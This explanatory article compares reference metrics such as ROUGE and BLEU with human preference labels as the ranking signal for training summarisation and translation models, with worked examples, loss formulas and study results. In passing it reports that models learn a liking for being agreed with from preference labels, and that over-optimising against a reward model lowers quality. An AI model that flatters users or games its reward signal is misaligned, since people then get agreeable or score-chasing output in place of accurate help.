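# Replacing reference-based metrics with human preference labels as the ranking signal for training text generators

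## Two ways to say which output is better

A text generator is a language model that takes an input, such as a news article or a question, and writes an output, such as a summary or an answer. Several training methods rely on comparing outputs. The model writes a handful of outputs, called *candidates*, for the same input. Whatever ranks them is called the *ranking signal*. Training then makes the better candidates more probable relative to the worse ones.

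Until about 2022, the ranking signal was usually a *reference metric*, an automatic score of how closely a candidate matches a *reference*. A reference is a text supplied, usually by a person, as the correct or exemplary output for that input. The two best-known reference metrics are ROUGE, from summarisation, and BLEU, from machine translation. The alternative is to show people two candidates and ask which is better. Researchers were already training language models this way in 2019, but the approach became dominant after ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The two signals are not interchangeable, because a metric gives every candidate a number, while a person's verdict applies only to the pair being compared.

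### The probability of a whole output

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token, based on the input and on the tokens already written. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear gives the probability of the whole output:

P(output | input) = P(token 1 | input) × P(token 2 | input, token 1) × … × P(last token | input, all earlier tokens)

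If an output has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.09. For an output of several hundred tokens the product is extremely small, so practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is the *sequence log-probability*, which in this example is ln 0.09, or about −2.4. A value closer to zero means a more probable output.

Every extra token makes the sum more negative, which penalizes long outputs. Ten tokens with probability 0.4 each add up to −9.2, while twenty tokens with probability 0.5 each add up to −13.9, so the longer text scores lower even though each of its tokens is more probable. To correct for this, *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) divides the log-probability by the output's length raised to an adjustable power. With the power set to 1, the shorter text in this example scores −0.92 and the longer one −0.69,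 so the longer text ranks higher.

Ordinary training, known as maximum likelihood training, takes one input and its reference and adjusts the model to raise the log-probability of the reference. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative of that log-probability. Suppose the model could write two summaries of an article, one with a small omission and one with a serious error. Neither is the reference, so the loss has no term that compares them. Liu and colleagues consider the extreme case of a model with a loss of exactly zero. It would put all its probability on the reference, so both summaries would have probability zero, as would a string of gibberish.

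Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* that most datasets for text generation have a single reference per input. The model therefore has to generalise to rank all other outputs correctly. In principle, more references would solve the problem. If a dataset held hundreds of human summaries of each article, the model would learn to give common kinds of summary more probability than rare ones.

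A text generator may be poor at assigning higher probability to better outputs. Liu and colleagues had BART, a summarisation model, produce two summaries for each of a set of news articles, and checked whether it gave the higher probability to the summary with the higher ROUGE score. It did so 54.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. BART is small and old by current standards, and the test relies on ROUGE to decide which summary is better, so the figure should not be applied to present models. Other evidence does not depend on one model. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier findings that searching more widely for the most probable output makes quality worse past a certain point, whereas a wider search should help if more probable outputs were better.

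This is why training adds a ranking signal. A *calibration loss* trains the model to assign probabilities to several candidates in the same order as the ranking signal. BRIO and SLiC, the method of Zhao and colleagues, both use such a loss, and both ranked candidates by similarity to a reference.

### Scoring a candidate against a reference

ROUGE and BLEU both count shared *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words. "The library" is a 2-gram. ROUGE in its original form measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that turn up in the candidate:

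ROUGE-n recall = (n-grams shared by candidate and reference) ÷ (n-grams in the reference)

A word that occurs three times in the reference and once in the candidate counts as one match. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs, while ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall alone would favour a candidate that rambles on until it has hit every word, so summarisation papers, BRIO among them, usually report an F1 score. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that turn up in the reference:

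F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

BLEU starts from precision. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2001), in *Bleu*, noticed that plain precision is easy to fool. Against the reference "The cat is on the mat", the candidate "the the the the the the the" has a precision of 7/7, because every one of its words occurs in the reference. They therefore capped the credit for each n-gram at the number of times it occurs in any single reference, which brings this candidate down to 2/7. BLEU computes the capped precision p₁ for single words, p₂ for pairs, and so on up to p₄, and takes their geometric mean. It then multiplies by a brevity penalty (BP), since a two-word candidate could otherwise get perfect precision:

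BLEU = BP × exp(¼ ln p₁ + ¼ ln p₂ + ¼ ln p₃ + ¼ ln p₄)

BP = 1 if the candidate is longer than the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − r/c)

Here c is the length of the candidate and r is the length of the reference. If there are several references, r is the length of the one closest in length to the candidate.

A small invented case shows how the counting can go wrong. Take a one-sentence reference summary and two candidates, ignoring capitals and punctuation:

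- Reference: "The council rejected the plan to close the library."
- Candidate A: "Councillors voted to keep the library open."
- Candidate B: "The council approved the plan to close the library."

Candidate A is a good paraphrase, while candidate B reports the opposite of what happened. The reference has nine words. A has seven words and shares three with the reference ("to", "the" and "library"). B has nine words and shares eight, all except "approved".

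| | Recall | Precision | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A (true) | 3/9 = 0.33 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Candidate B (false) | 8/9 = 0.89 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 0.89 |

A scores even lower when the metric uses longer n-grams. Its ROUGE-2 F1 is 0.14, compared with 0.75 for B. On BLEU, B gets 0.66 and A gets zero, because BLEU uses a geometric mean of n-gram precisions, which is zero if any of them is zero, and A shares no three-word sequence with the reference. A calibration loss that ranked the summaries by any of these scores would train the model to assign a higher probability to B, the false summary, than to A, the true one.

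The example is contrived, and it does not show how often such reversals happen. It does show that training uses BLEU for something it wasn't designed to do. Papineni and colleagues wanted to rank translation systems, and they pooled the counts over a test set of about 500 sentences, where one unlucky paraphrase has little effect on the total. They expected zero precisions to be extremely rare at that scale. Training requires comparing individual candidates for one input, where nothing averages out. People who use BLEU on single outputs therefore have to adjust it. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing, a small correction to the counts that stops one missing run of words from reducing the whole score to zero.

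### Asking which of two candidates is better

A *preference label* is a judgement that one of two candidates for the same input is better, or that they tie. Usually an annotator reads the input and both candidates and picks one. Some teams ask for more detail, such as a rating on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but according to Lambert they commonly reduce the answer to a winner and a loser before training on it.

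Anyone who knows that the library stayed open would pick candidate A over candidate B without needing a reference. According to Lambert, the method also works because people and models find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But the label is only relative. A gets the same label over B whether both are good or both are wrong and A is just less wrong.

To get from scattered pairwise verdicts to something like a score, most of the field uses the *Bradley–Terry model*. Zermelo described it in 1928, and Bradley and Terry arrived at it independently in 1952, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) relates. The model supposes that each candidate has a hidden positive strength, and that a candidate's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. If we write each strength as e raised to a score r, the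 formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 0.5, and large positive differences give probabilities close to 1. Suppose candidate A scores 1.2 and candidate B scores −1.0. The difference is 2.2, and the sigmoid of 2.2 is 0.90, so the model predicts that A wins nine comparisons in ten. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the prediction, since the formula uses only the difference.

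The model therefore makes fairly strong assumptions about people. Suppose a candidate C, "The council discussed the library", has a score of 0.1. A leads C by 1.1 and C leads B by 1.1, so each has a 75% chance of winning, or odds of three to one. The odds multiply along the chain, so A must beat B at nine to one. If annotators preferred A to C and C to B at those rates but were evenly split between A and B, they would contradict the model whatever scores we chose. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind the model and states that real preferences violate both. The first is that only score differences matter. The second is that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats C and C beats B, then A very probably beats B. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, which seems fair.

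Annotators cannot compare every pair of candidates that will ever come up in training. A *reward model* fills the gap. It is a model trained on preference labels to give any single candidate a score. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small layer that turns its internal representation of the input and candidate into one number. During training the reward model scores both members of a labelled pair, and the loss is

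−ln sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser))

With the scores above, a label for A over B produces a loss of about 0.1, and a label for B over A a loss of about 2.3, so the second label would pull the two scores strongly towards each other. After many thousands of pairs the reward model can score candidates that no annotator has seen, and it can sit where ROUGE used to sit in the training loop. (Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, leaves out the separate reward model and trains the generator on the pairs themselves.)

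The reward model returns a number that looks like a ROUGE score but has no fixed scale. Both candidates in a pair answer the same input, so adding five points to the score of every summary of one article would not change the loss. Scores for summaries of different articles, such as 1.2 for one and 0.8 for another, therefore can't be compared on the basis of pairwise training alone. This doesn't affect the ranking of candidates for a single input.

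### The two signals side by side

| | Reference metric | Preference label |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | At least one reference for each input | Two candidates for the same input and someone to compare them |
| What it returns | A number for any candidate | One bit about one pair, ties aside; a reward model turns many such bits into a number for any candidate |
| Where the cost falls | Writing the references, once | Judging each new pair |
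| What it treats as ideal | The reference, word for word | No particular text; whatever the annotators would pick over the alternatives |

Once references exist, a metric takes far less time and labour to run than human evaluation. Papineni and colleagues proposed BLEU because human evaluations of translations took weeks or months and the labour could not be reused, whereas a set of references can be reused indefinitely and each evaluation takes seconds. Speed also matters in training, where the ranking signal must score many candidates. Chang and colleagues report that scoring with BLEU can be up to 48 times faster than with a reward model of 8 billion parameters. However, they also note that for complex, open-ended requests, a high-quality reference can cost more than a preference judgement. A request for a poem, for example, has no single right answer to use as a reference.

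Estimates of the price of a preference label vary widely. Lambert puts a human label in 2026 at around $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large labelling project with fewer than 20 trained annotators, estimates $0.10 to $0.70 and between ten seconds and five minutes of work per pair. Lambert estimates that a label from an *LLM judge*, a general language model prompted to do the comparing, costs less than one cent. None of these figures includes the cost of replacing labels that go out of date, which a team has to keep doing as it improves its generator. A team can reuse a reference to score any later model's candidates, but a preference label concerns two specific texts, and Lambert reports that labels are most useful when those texts come from the current family of models.

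BLEU gives its maximum score of 1 to almost nothing except a candidate identical to a reference. When Papineni and colleagues scored a human translator's work, the same translation got 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two. Preference labels don't treat a reference as the ideal output, so an annotator can prefer a candidate to the reference itself. The ideal depends instead on the annotators' taste, including preferences that nobody wrote into the instructions. Lambert lists a liking for long answers, for certain formatting and for being agreed with among the habits that models pick up from the labels.

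## What a reference metric supplied to the training loss

BRIO and SLiC, the two calibration methods from 2022, start from a model that ordinary training has already taught to summarise. They then follow the same procedure:

1. The model writes a set of candidates for each input in its training data.
2. A program scores every candidate against that input's reference.
3. The program sorts the candidates by score.
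4. Training adjusts the model so that its probabilities follow the sorted order.

Preference labels later entered at steps 2 and 3, and much of the rest stayed the same.

For the first step, Liu and colleagues generated 16 candidates per article with diverse beam search. Beam search builds outputs one token at a time and keeps only the most probable partial texts. The diverse version also penalises candidates for resembling one another, which gives a wider range of quality. Zhao and colleagues used 15 candidates from ordinary beam search and found that the choice of method mattered little, since the worst of the three they tried kept about 90% of the gain from the best.

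Scoring 16 candidates for an article orders all 120 pairs of them. CNN/DailyMail, a news dataset that both teams used, has about 287,000 training articles, so the metric could order about 34 million pairs. The references cost nothing extra, because the news sites had already published bullet-point highlights with their articles. At Lambert's price of a dollar or more per human label, labelling the same pairs would cost over $34 million. A labelling project wouldn't need to buy every label, since many follow from others, but it will usually cover a tiny fraction of the pairs that ROUGE covered. Ranking by score also guarantees a transitive order, which separate human judgments of pairs do not.

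*Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) measured how much it helps to regenerate the candidates as the model changes. In German–English translation, training on new candidates at every step reached 32.85 BLEU, compared with 32.44 for a set generated once at the start. Training on the fixed set was 26 times faster, but the extra time for new candidates went into generating the text rather than scoring it. Liu and colleagues repeated their procedure on the improved model's candidates and gained a further 0.23 ROUGE-1 points. With human labels, each new set of candidates needs another round of annotation.

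The reference had a second job. Both methods kept training on the reference text itself while they trained on the ranking:

total loss = ordinary loss on the reference + γ × calibration loss

BRIO did best on CNN/DailyMail when its ranking loss was weighted 100 times as heavily (γ = 100) as the ordinary cross-entropy loss on reference summaries. When Liu and colleagues dropped the cross-entropy loss altogether, the model could still rank summaries but could no longer write them. SLiC depended on that loss much less, and kept about 85% of its gain without it. Zhao and colleagues also tried penalising the model for drifting from its own earlier predictions, which worked as well as the cross-entropy loss. They measured the drift on reference texts, though in principle any text would do. A team with preference labels and no references therefore has to find a new ranking signal and probably also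 a new way to keep the model able to write.

### Turning scores into a loss

Number the candidates from best to worst, and write f(i) for the length-normalised log-probability of candidate i. BRIO's loss is

sum over all pairs with i < j of max(0, f(j) − f(i) + (j − i) × λ)

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better candidate, ranked i, leads the worse one, ranked j, by (j − i) × λ. This required lead is the *margin*, and Liu and colleagues tuned the constant λ for each dataset. The margin is λ for neighbours in the ranking and 15λ for the first and sixteenth candidates. ROUGE scores determine the ranking, but the loss formula uses only the candidates' positions in it.

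Zhao and colleagues compared this loss with three others. In the table, s is a candidate's score, P is its probability and β is a constant that sets the size of the margin.

| Loss | Formula | What it takes from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | max(0, β − log P(better) + log P(worse)) | Which of the two is higher |
| Margin | max(0, β × (s(better) − s(worse)) − log P(better) + log P(worse)) | Which is higher, and by how much |
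| List-wise rank (BRIO's) | sum over pairs of max(0, β × (j − i) − log P(i) + log P(j)) | Positions in the sorted list |
| Expected reward | −(sum over candidates of s(i) × P(i)) ÷ (sum of all P(i)) | The scores themselves |

The expected reward loss uses a weighted average of the candidates' scores instead of comparing pairs. The weights are the candidates' probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. Training raises the average by moving probability towards high-scoring candidates.

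### Four candidates

Suppose that the model writes four summaries of an article, and that they score 0.52, 0.47, 0.46 and 0.30 on ROUGE-1. Sorting them gives six ordered pairs without any labelling. The three pairwise losses require these leads in log-probability:

| Pair | Score gap | Rank | List-wise rank | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 0.05 | β | β | 0.05β |
| 2 over 3 | 0.01 | β | β | 0.01β |
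| 3 over 4 | 0.16 | β | β | 0.16β |
| 1 over 3 | 0.06 | β | 2β | 0.06β |
| 2 over 4 | 0.17 | β | 2β | 0.17β |
| 1 over 4 | 0.22 | β | 3β | 0.22β |

Candidates 2 and 3 are 0.01 apart in ROUGE-1 F1, and candidates 3 and 4 are 0.16 apart. If the summary and the reference both have 50 words, one extra matching word raises ROUGE-1 F1 by 0.02, so the first gap is equivalent to about half a word and the second to about eight words. The rank loss and the list-wise loss require the same lead for both pairs, while the margin loss requires a lead 16 times larger for the second pair.

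The list-wise loss can even require a larger lead where the gap in scores is smaller. It requires twice the lead for candidate 1 over candidate 3, where the gap is 0.06, as for candidate 3 over candidate 4, where the gap is 0.16. This happens because the required lead depends on how many places apart two candidates rank, regardless of how much their scores differ.

Suppose the model gives candidates 2, 3 and 4 log-probabilities of −31, −30 and −36. It ranks the close pair, 2 and 3, slightly the wrong way round and the wide pair, 3 and 4, the right way round. Zhao and colleagues set β to 10 for the rank loss in their final models, which gives a loss of 10 + 31 − 30 = 11 for the close pair and 10 + 30 − 36 = 4 for the wide pair. For the margin loss, we can set β to 100 to keep the numbers round. The required leads are then 1 and 16, so the close pair has a loss of 2 and the wide pair a loss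 of 10. Most of the rank loss therefore comes from the pair that differs by half a word of overlap, while most of the margin loss comes from the pair that differs by eight words.

The totals exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Both losses push a pair's log-probabilities apart equally hard until the pair reaches its required lead, so the margin only determines when the pushing stops. The margin loss stops once candidate 2 leads candidate 3 by 1, while the rank loss continues until the lead reaches 10, which would make candidate 2 about 22,000 times as probable. Over 50 tokens, that requires each token to be only about 22% more probable on average.

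The expected reward loss pushes each candidate's probability up or down according to how far its score is from the current average. If all four candidates were equally probable, the average would be about 0.44. Candidates 2 and 3 would get almost the same small push upwards, and candidate 4 would get a much larger push downwards. But the loss also weights each push by the candidate's share of the total probability. With the log-probabilities above, candidate 4 already has well under 1% of the total, so the loss would barely push it.

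### How well it worked

BART gave the better summary, as judged by ROUGE, the higher probability in 54.8% of pairs, and BRIO's training raised that share to 79.6%. The pairs were easy because Liu and colleagues took the best and worst of each article's candidates, which averaged 54.0 and 33.5 ROUGE-1 points out of 100. Over a full set of 16 candidates, BRIO followed the metric only loosely. When each model scored its own candidates, the rank correlation between its probabilities and ROUGE-1 rose from 0.05 for BART to 0.18 for BRIO, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation.

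The summaries themselves improved more clearly, at least by ROUGE. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.29 to 47.78, the best published result at the time. When Liu and colleagues widened the beam from 4 to 100, BART's score fell by 1.5 points, while BRIO's rose by almost half a point.

Training a model to compare candidates can correct some errors it learns by copying references. Of 11,490 reference summaries, 331 contained the phrase "click here", left over from the news sites' links. BART had learned to produce the phrase and included it in 96 of its summaries, while BRIO never did. Liu and colleagues suggest that candidates with the phrase rarely scored well, so training made them less probable.

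SLiC's results were similar. With a 2-billion-parameter model, Zhao and colleagues raised ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail from 44.31 to 47.97, and they matched or beat the best published results on eight datasets. They also tested the parts of the method separately on four summarisation datasets, using a smaller model. The figures below are relative gains in an overall ROUGE score over the same model before calibration.

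| What they varied | Option | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Score used for ranking | ROUGE | 3.26% |
| | Similarity in the model's own representations | 3.20% |
| | Similarity of token embeddings | 1.64% |
| Loss | Rank | 4.27% |
| | Margin | 3.63% |
| | List-wise rank | 3.49% |
| | Expected reward | 3.47% |

The second option roughly measures shared meaning instead of shared words. As the model processes a text, it represents each token as a list of numbers that depends on the input and the preceding tokens. SLiC compares these representations for the candidate and the reference, so a paraphrase can get credit without repeating the reference's words. This option did as well as ROUGE, even though ROUGE was also used to evaluate the results. The third option, which compares token embeddings that ignore context, did much worse.

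### Whether the size of the gap mattered

The simplest loss, which ignores the size of the gaps between candidates, performed best. Zhao and colleagues concluded from the second half of the table that the relative order of candidates matters more than the absolute value of their similarity to the reference. If so, the result favors switching to preference labels, which provide an order and little else.

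The evidence that the rank loss beats the margin loss is weaker than it looks in the table. Its lead is 0.64 percentage points of relative gain, or about 0.2 ROUGE points. The expected reward loss appears in four of the SLiC comparisons with the same listed settings except for how the team chose the learning rate, and its gain ranges from 3.20% to 3.96%, a wider spread than the rank loss's lead. On one of the four datasets, a collection of Reddit posts, the rank loss had the lowest ROUGE-1 of the four losses.

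An earlier comparison by Edunov and colleagues ranked the losses differently. They trained each model five times from different random starting points. Expected risk, another name for the expected reward loss, scored highest at 32.84 BLEU. Three losses with score-based margins scored between 32.55 and 32.71, and a loss that used the scores only to pick the best candidate scored 32.68. Ordinary training reached 32.23 at best, so all of these losses helped, and the choice among them made little difference. The safest reading of the two studies is that nobody has shown much benefit from using graded scores in the loss, though neither study rules one out.

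Another problem with graded scores is that a gap of a given size may not mean the same thing for every input. In one experiment, Edunov and colleagues rescaled the BLEU scores within each set of candidates because short sentences have a wider range of scores and would otherwise dominate training. A loss that uses only the order of the candidates does not need this rescaling.

The size of the gap may be more useful for deciding which candidates to train on. *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* (Adams, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) applied BRIO's loss to long scientific and clinical documents. Only four candidates per document fitted in memory, so the researchers had to choose them from a pool of 20. Sets with the widest score gaps improved relevance, a combination of ROUGE and a related metric, by an average of 0.110 standard deviations, compared with 0.067 for sets with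 the narrowest gaps. But four candidates picked at random also gave 0.110, which supports avoiding near-identical candidates but not seeking out extreme ones. The paper claims only a trend, because the sets also differed in other ways.

A preference label that records only the winner doesn't show how close the pair was. With ROUGE, a team could see that candidates 2 and 3 were 0.01 apart and drop the pair. SLiC-HF and RRHF, two methods from 2023, kept this type of ranking loss but took the order from human preferences or reward models.

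### ROUGE as both teacher and examiner

All of these gains share a weakness, because they were measured with the same kind of metric used in training. BRIO, for example, ranked candidates by ROUGE and then reported ROUGE. To test whether this mattered, Liu and colleagues trained a second version on BERTScore, which compares words by their neural representations instead of their spelling. Each version improved on both metrics, which they took as a sign that the model was not exploiting the quirks of either. This is reasonable evidence against narrow tricks with word overlap, but it can't show that the summaries were better, because both metrics measure closeness to the same reference. SLiC's use of the model's own representations has the same limit.

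*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) later collected human judgements of BRIO, and the results depended on what the annotators compared the summaries with. On a scale from 1 to 5, annotators who judged similarity to the reference gave BRIO 3.07 and BART 2.93. Annotators who judged how well the summaries covered the article gave BRIO 3.49 and BART 3.52. BRIO had learned to write summaries more like the references, but annotators did not rate them as covering the articles any better. The sample was only 100 articles and agreement among the annotators was low, so the coverage result is better read as a tie than as a loss for BRIO. The references themselves scored 2.94 for coverage, lower than any of the models in that comparison.

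Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, found that participants overwhelmingly preferred GPT-3's summaries to BRIO's, although GPT-3 scored about 7 ROUGE-L points lower than the earlier leading models.

The references themselves are part of the problem. *BRIDO* (Lee, Goka and Ko, 2025) aimed to reduce invented content, meaning claims in a summary that the article does not support, and first checked whether BRIO had already done so. One of its measures, QAFactEval, generates questions from a summary and checks whether the article gives the same answers. On CNN/DailyMail, BART scored 80.6%, BRIO 65.9% and the references 48.6%. Training towards the references had apparently made the model more likely to reproduce their faults. These references are highlights written to accompany an article, not to replace it, and they often contain details that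 the article lacks. In some opinion pieces, for example, the highlights name the author but the article text does not.

These figures probably overstate the problem, because QAFactEval gives higher scores to summaries that copy sentences from the article, and BART copies more than BRIO does. When GPT-4 rated factual consistency from 1 to 5, BRIO scored slightly higher than BART, 4.45 to 4.42. Still, neither measure suggests that summaries with a higher ROUGE rank reliably contain less invented content.

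Lee and colleagues' method, BRIDO, keeps BRIO's procedure but ranks each candidate by its average ROUGE score against the other candidates and, optionally, the reference. The idea is that when a model writes 32 summaries of an article, details the article supports will tend to recur, while invented ones will vary. If most of the summaries name the right city and one names another, that one shares fewer words with the rest and ranks lower. The best versions weighted the other candidates and the reference equally. GPT-4's consistency rating rose by 6.25% over BRIO on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and by 3.82% on CNN/DailyMail. ROUGE-1 against the reference fell by a little over one point on each.

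If a model makes the same mistake in most of its candidates, BRIDO will reward the mistake. Lee and colleagues did no human evaluation, and they chose their final settings using the same GPT-4 ratings they report. Contrary to SLiC's result, their best models used margins proportional to the score gap, although they were searching over several other settings at the same time.

BRIDO shows that little of the procedure depends on the reference metric. The calibration loss requires a ranking of candidate outputs, which any source can supply. Later researchers trained BRIO on a language model's rankings, for example.

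## Testing whether the reference metric still agrees with people

A team that already has references and a metric should find out how well the metric ranks its current model's outputs before it pays for a large set of preference labels. The test needs only a few hundred human judgements:

1. Take a few hundred inputs that have references, and have the current model write two candidates for each, with the sampling settings used in training.
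2. Show people the input and the two candidates in random order, without the reference or the scores, and ask which is better.
3. Score both candidates with the metric.
4. Count the pairs on which the metric and the person pick the same winner, and divide by the number of pairs. The result is the metric's *agreement rate*.

Both candidates should come from the same model, because those are the pairs the metric will rank during training. A metric can agree well with people when comparing a weak model's outputs with a strong one's and still be useless for ranking a single model's candidates.

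The agreement rate should appear alongside three other figures. The first is the rate expected by chance, which is 50% if we leave out ties. The second is the rate for a rule that always picks the longer candidate. This rule often does better than chance because people tend to favour fuller answers, and a metric that can't beat it isn't worth running. The third is how often two people agree with each other, which requires a second person to judge some of the pairs.

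Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, recommend comparing the agreement translation metrics reach with the agreement human annotators reach. On chemical texts, the metrics they tested reached 0.78 to 0.83, while the human annotators reached 0.96.

A metric can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each person picks the better candidate 83% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two people would then agree on about 72% of pairs (0.83² + 0.17²), but a metric that was always right would agree with either of them on 83%.

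### How many pairs

The 95% interval around an agreement rate p measured on n pairs is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 200 pairs and a rate near 50%, this comes to plus or minus 7 points.

| Pairs | 95% interval near 50% |
|---|---|
| 50 | ± 14 points |
| 100 | ± 10 points |
| 200 | ± 7 points |
| 400 | ± 5 points |
| 1,000 | ± 3 points |
| 2,400 | ± 2 points |

The formula assumes independent pairs, so it is better to use 200 inputs with one pair each than 20 inputs with ten pairs each.

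Two hundred pairs are enough to recognise a metric that agrees with people 70% of the time, but too few to settle a close result. A metric that scores 57% has an interval from about 50% to 64%, which barely excludes chance. The comparison with the length rule is even less precise, because it depends only on the pairs where the metric and the rule pick different winners. If they differ on 80 of the 200 pairs, the interval around the difference between their rates of agreement with people is about plus or minus 9 points. A team that gets a close result should extend the test to about 1,000 pairs. At Lambert's price of a dollar or more per label, 200 pairs judged twice cost at least $400, which is little compared with the cost of a full labelling project.

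### The TL;DR study

The best-known test of this kind is part of a larger experiment in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The OpenAI team used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), and these summaries served as the references. To limit the influence of length, the team kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, which left about 123,000 posts.

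"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" first trained models to imitate the reference summaries. Hired labellers then compared pairs of summaries, producing a final dataset of 64,832 comparisons. The team trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores it gave the summariser's output, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

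The researchers took unusual care over the labels because an earlier project had produced summaries that its labellers liked but its researchers didn't. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the least accurate ones. On one set of summary pairs, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

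People preferred the summaries of the preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, which explains part of the gains. A statistical correction for length lowered their win rate by about 5 points, but the preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters still beat the references about 65% of the time.

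Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often various scorers agreed with a labeller. Each column in the table uses pairs from a single model. The last column is for CNN/DailyMail, the news dataset that BRIO and SLiC later used.

| Agreement with a labeller | 1.3B supervised | 6.7B supervised | 6.7B preference-trained | 6.7B supervised, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
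| Reward model (6.7B) | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% | 55.2% |
| Longer summary | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% | 62.4% |

On the supervised models' Reddit summaries, ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time, roughly as often as a rule that picks the longer summary. On the preference-trained model's summaries, it did no better than chance. On news summaries, it did 7 points worse than the length rule.

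Harder pairs could account for most of ROUGE's fall from 57% to 50%, which makes the fall weaker evidence against ROUGE. Labellers found the preference-trained model's summaries harder to tell apart, and their agreement with each other dropped by about 10 points. On the 6.7B supervised model, ROUGE covered a third of the distance from chance to the labellers' own agreement. The same fraction on the preference-trained model would be about 53.5%, just inside the 95% interval around ROUGE's result (46% to 54%). Even so, a team choosing a ranking signal for that model would have had little reason to pick ROUGE, because the reward model reached 62.3% on the same kind of pairs.

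However, on the few news pairs judged by three or more labellers, ROUGE agreed with the majority 75% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the length rule. Majority votes are less noisy than single labels, so this result deserves some weight, but its standard error implies only about 40 pairs. On the preference-trained model's summaries, with about 20 such pairs, ROUGE agreed with the majority 35% of the time.

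### Letting the metric choose

An agreement rate describes typical pairs, but training keeps pushing the model towards whatever scores highest. Best-of-N selection tests the metric under that kind of pressure. The model generates N candidates, and people compare the one that scores highest on the metric with the reference. Raising N increases the pressure without any training. Because the method uses only the order of the scores, it can compare ROUGE and a reward model fairly even though their scores are on different scales.

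Stiennon and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling on the 1.3B supervised model, with N as high as 2,048. Quality peaked at a smaller N and a substantially lower level when they selected outputs by ROUGE than when they used a reward model. Optimizing against a reward model also lowers quality if taken far enough.

A team could add a small version of this check to the agreement test. If people don't prefer the metric's highest-scoring output among 16 candidates to a random one, training on that metric's ranking is unlikely to help.

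### Outputs better than the reference

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) explain in *SLiC-HF* that a metric that measures similarity to a reference cannot measure improvement beyond it. ROUGE gives its maximum score to the reference, so it always ranks the reference above any other text. That ranking agrees with people 57% of the time when the other summary comes from the large supervised model, but only 39% of the time when it comes from the 1.3B preference-trained model. The metric and the references are the same in both cases, so agreement falls because the model's summaries are better.

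The same paper applies SLiC's ranking loss to the TL;DR labels. In one version, ROUGE-L fell from 26.8 to 25.5, while the share of summaries that a trained ranking model preferred to the references rose from 45% to 86%. The second figure probably overstates the improvement, because that ranking model had also chosen the training pairs. But people who saw four summaries of each of 100 posts chose the new model's as the best 73% of the time and the reference 13% of the time. The new summaries were longer, about 38 words instead of 24, but people still preferred them when the researchers compared summaries of similar length.

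Even if the structural argument is right, a metric may still be useful after a model surpasses its references. Two candidates may both be better than the reference, but if one gets a name wrong that the reference has right, overlap could still detect the error. We need the agreement test to find out how often this happens.

Translation has reached the same point. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) compared human reference translations, which the field calls "gold", with the output of GPT-4 and ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model. The comparison used 2,009 sentences from FLORES-200, a well-regarded dataset, in each direction between English and five other languages. In one example, the Chinese source names Haiti's electoral council. The reference gives only the abbreviation "CEP", while both models write the name out.

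Two neural scorers rated each translation using only the source and the translation itself, without a reference to compare it to. For translation into English, one scorer rated ALMA above the reference on 73% of sentences and the other on 60%. The corresponding figures for GPT-4 were 79% and 54%. For translation out of English, the references had slightly higher average scores, although the models' translations still scored higher on 35% to 49% of sentences.

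Xu and colleagues then stopped treating the reference as the target. For each sentence, they ranked the reference and the two model translations by the scorers' average, with the best as the winner and the worst as the loser. Their loss raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's and also trains on the winner directly. Training with this loss raised ALMA's average on one scorer from 82.7 to 85.7 for translation out of English, while ordinary training on the winners alone gave 82.4. Bilingual readers of 400 Chinese–English examples also preferred the new model, rating it 5.16 out of 6 and the old one 4.86.

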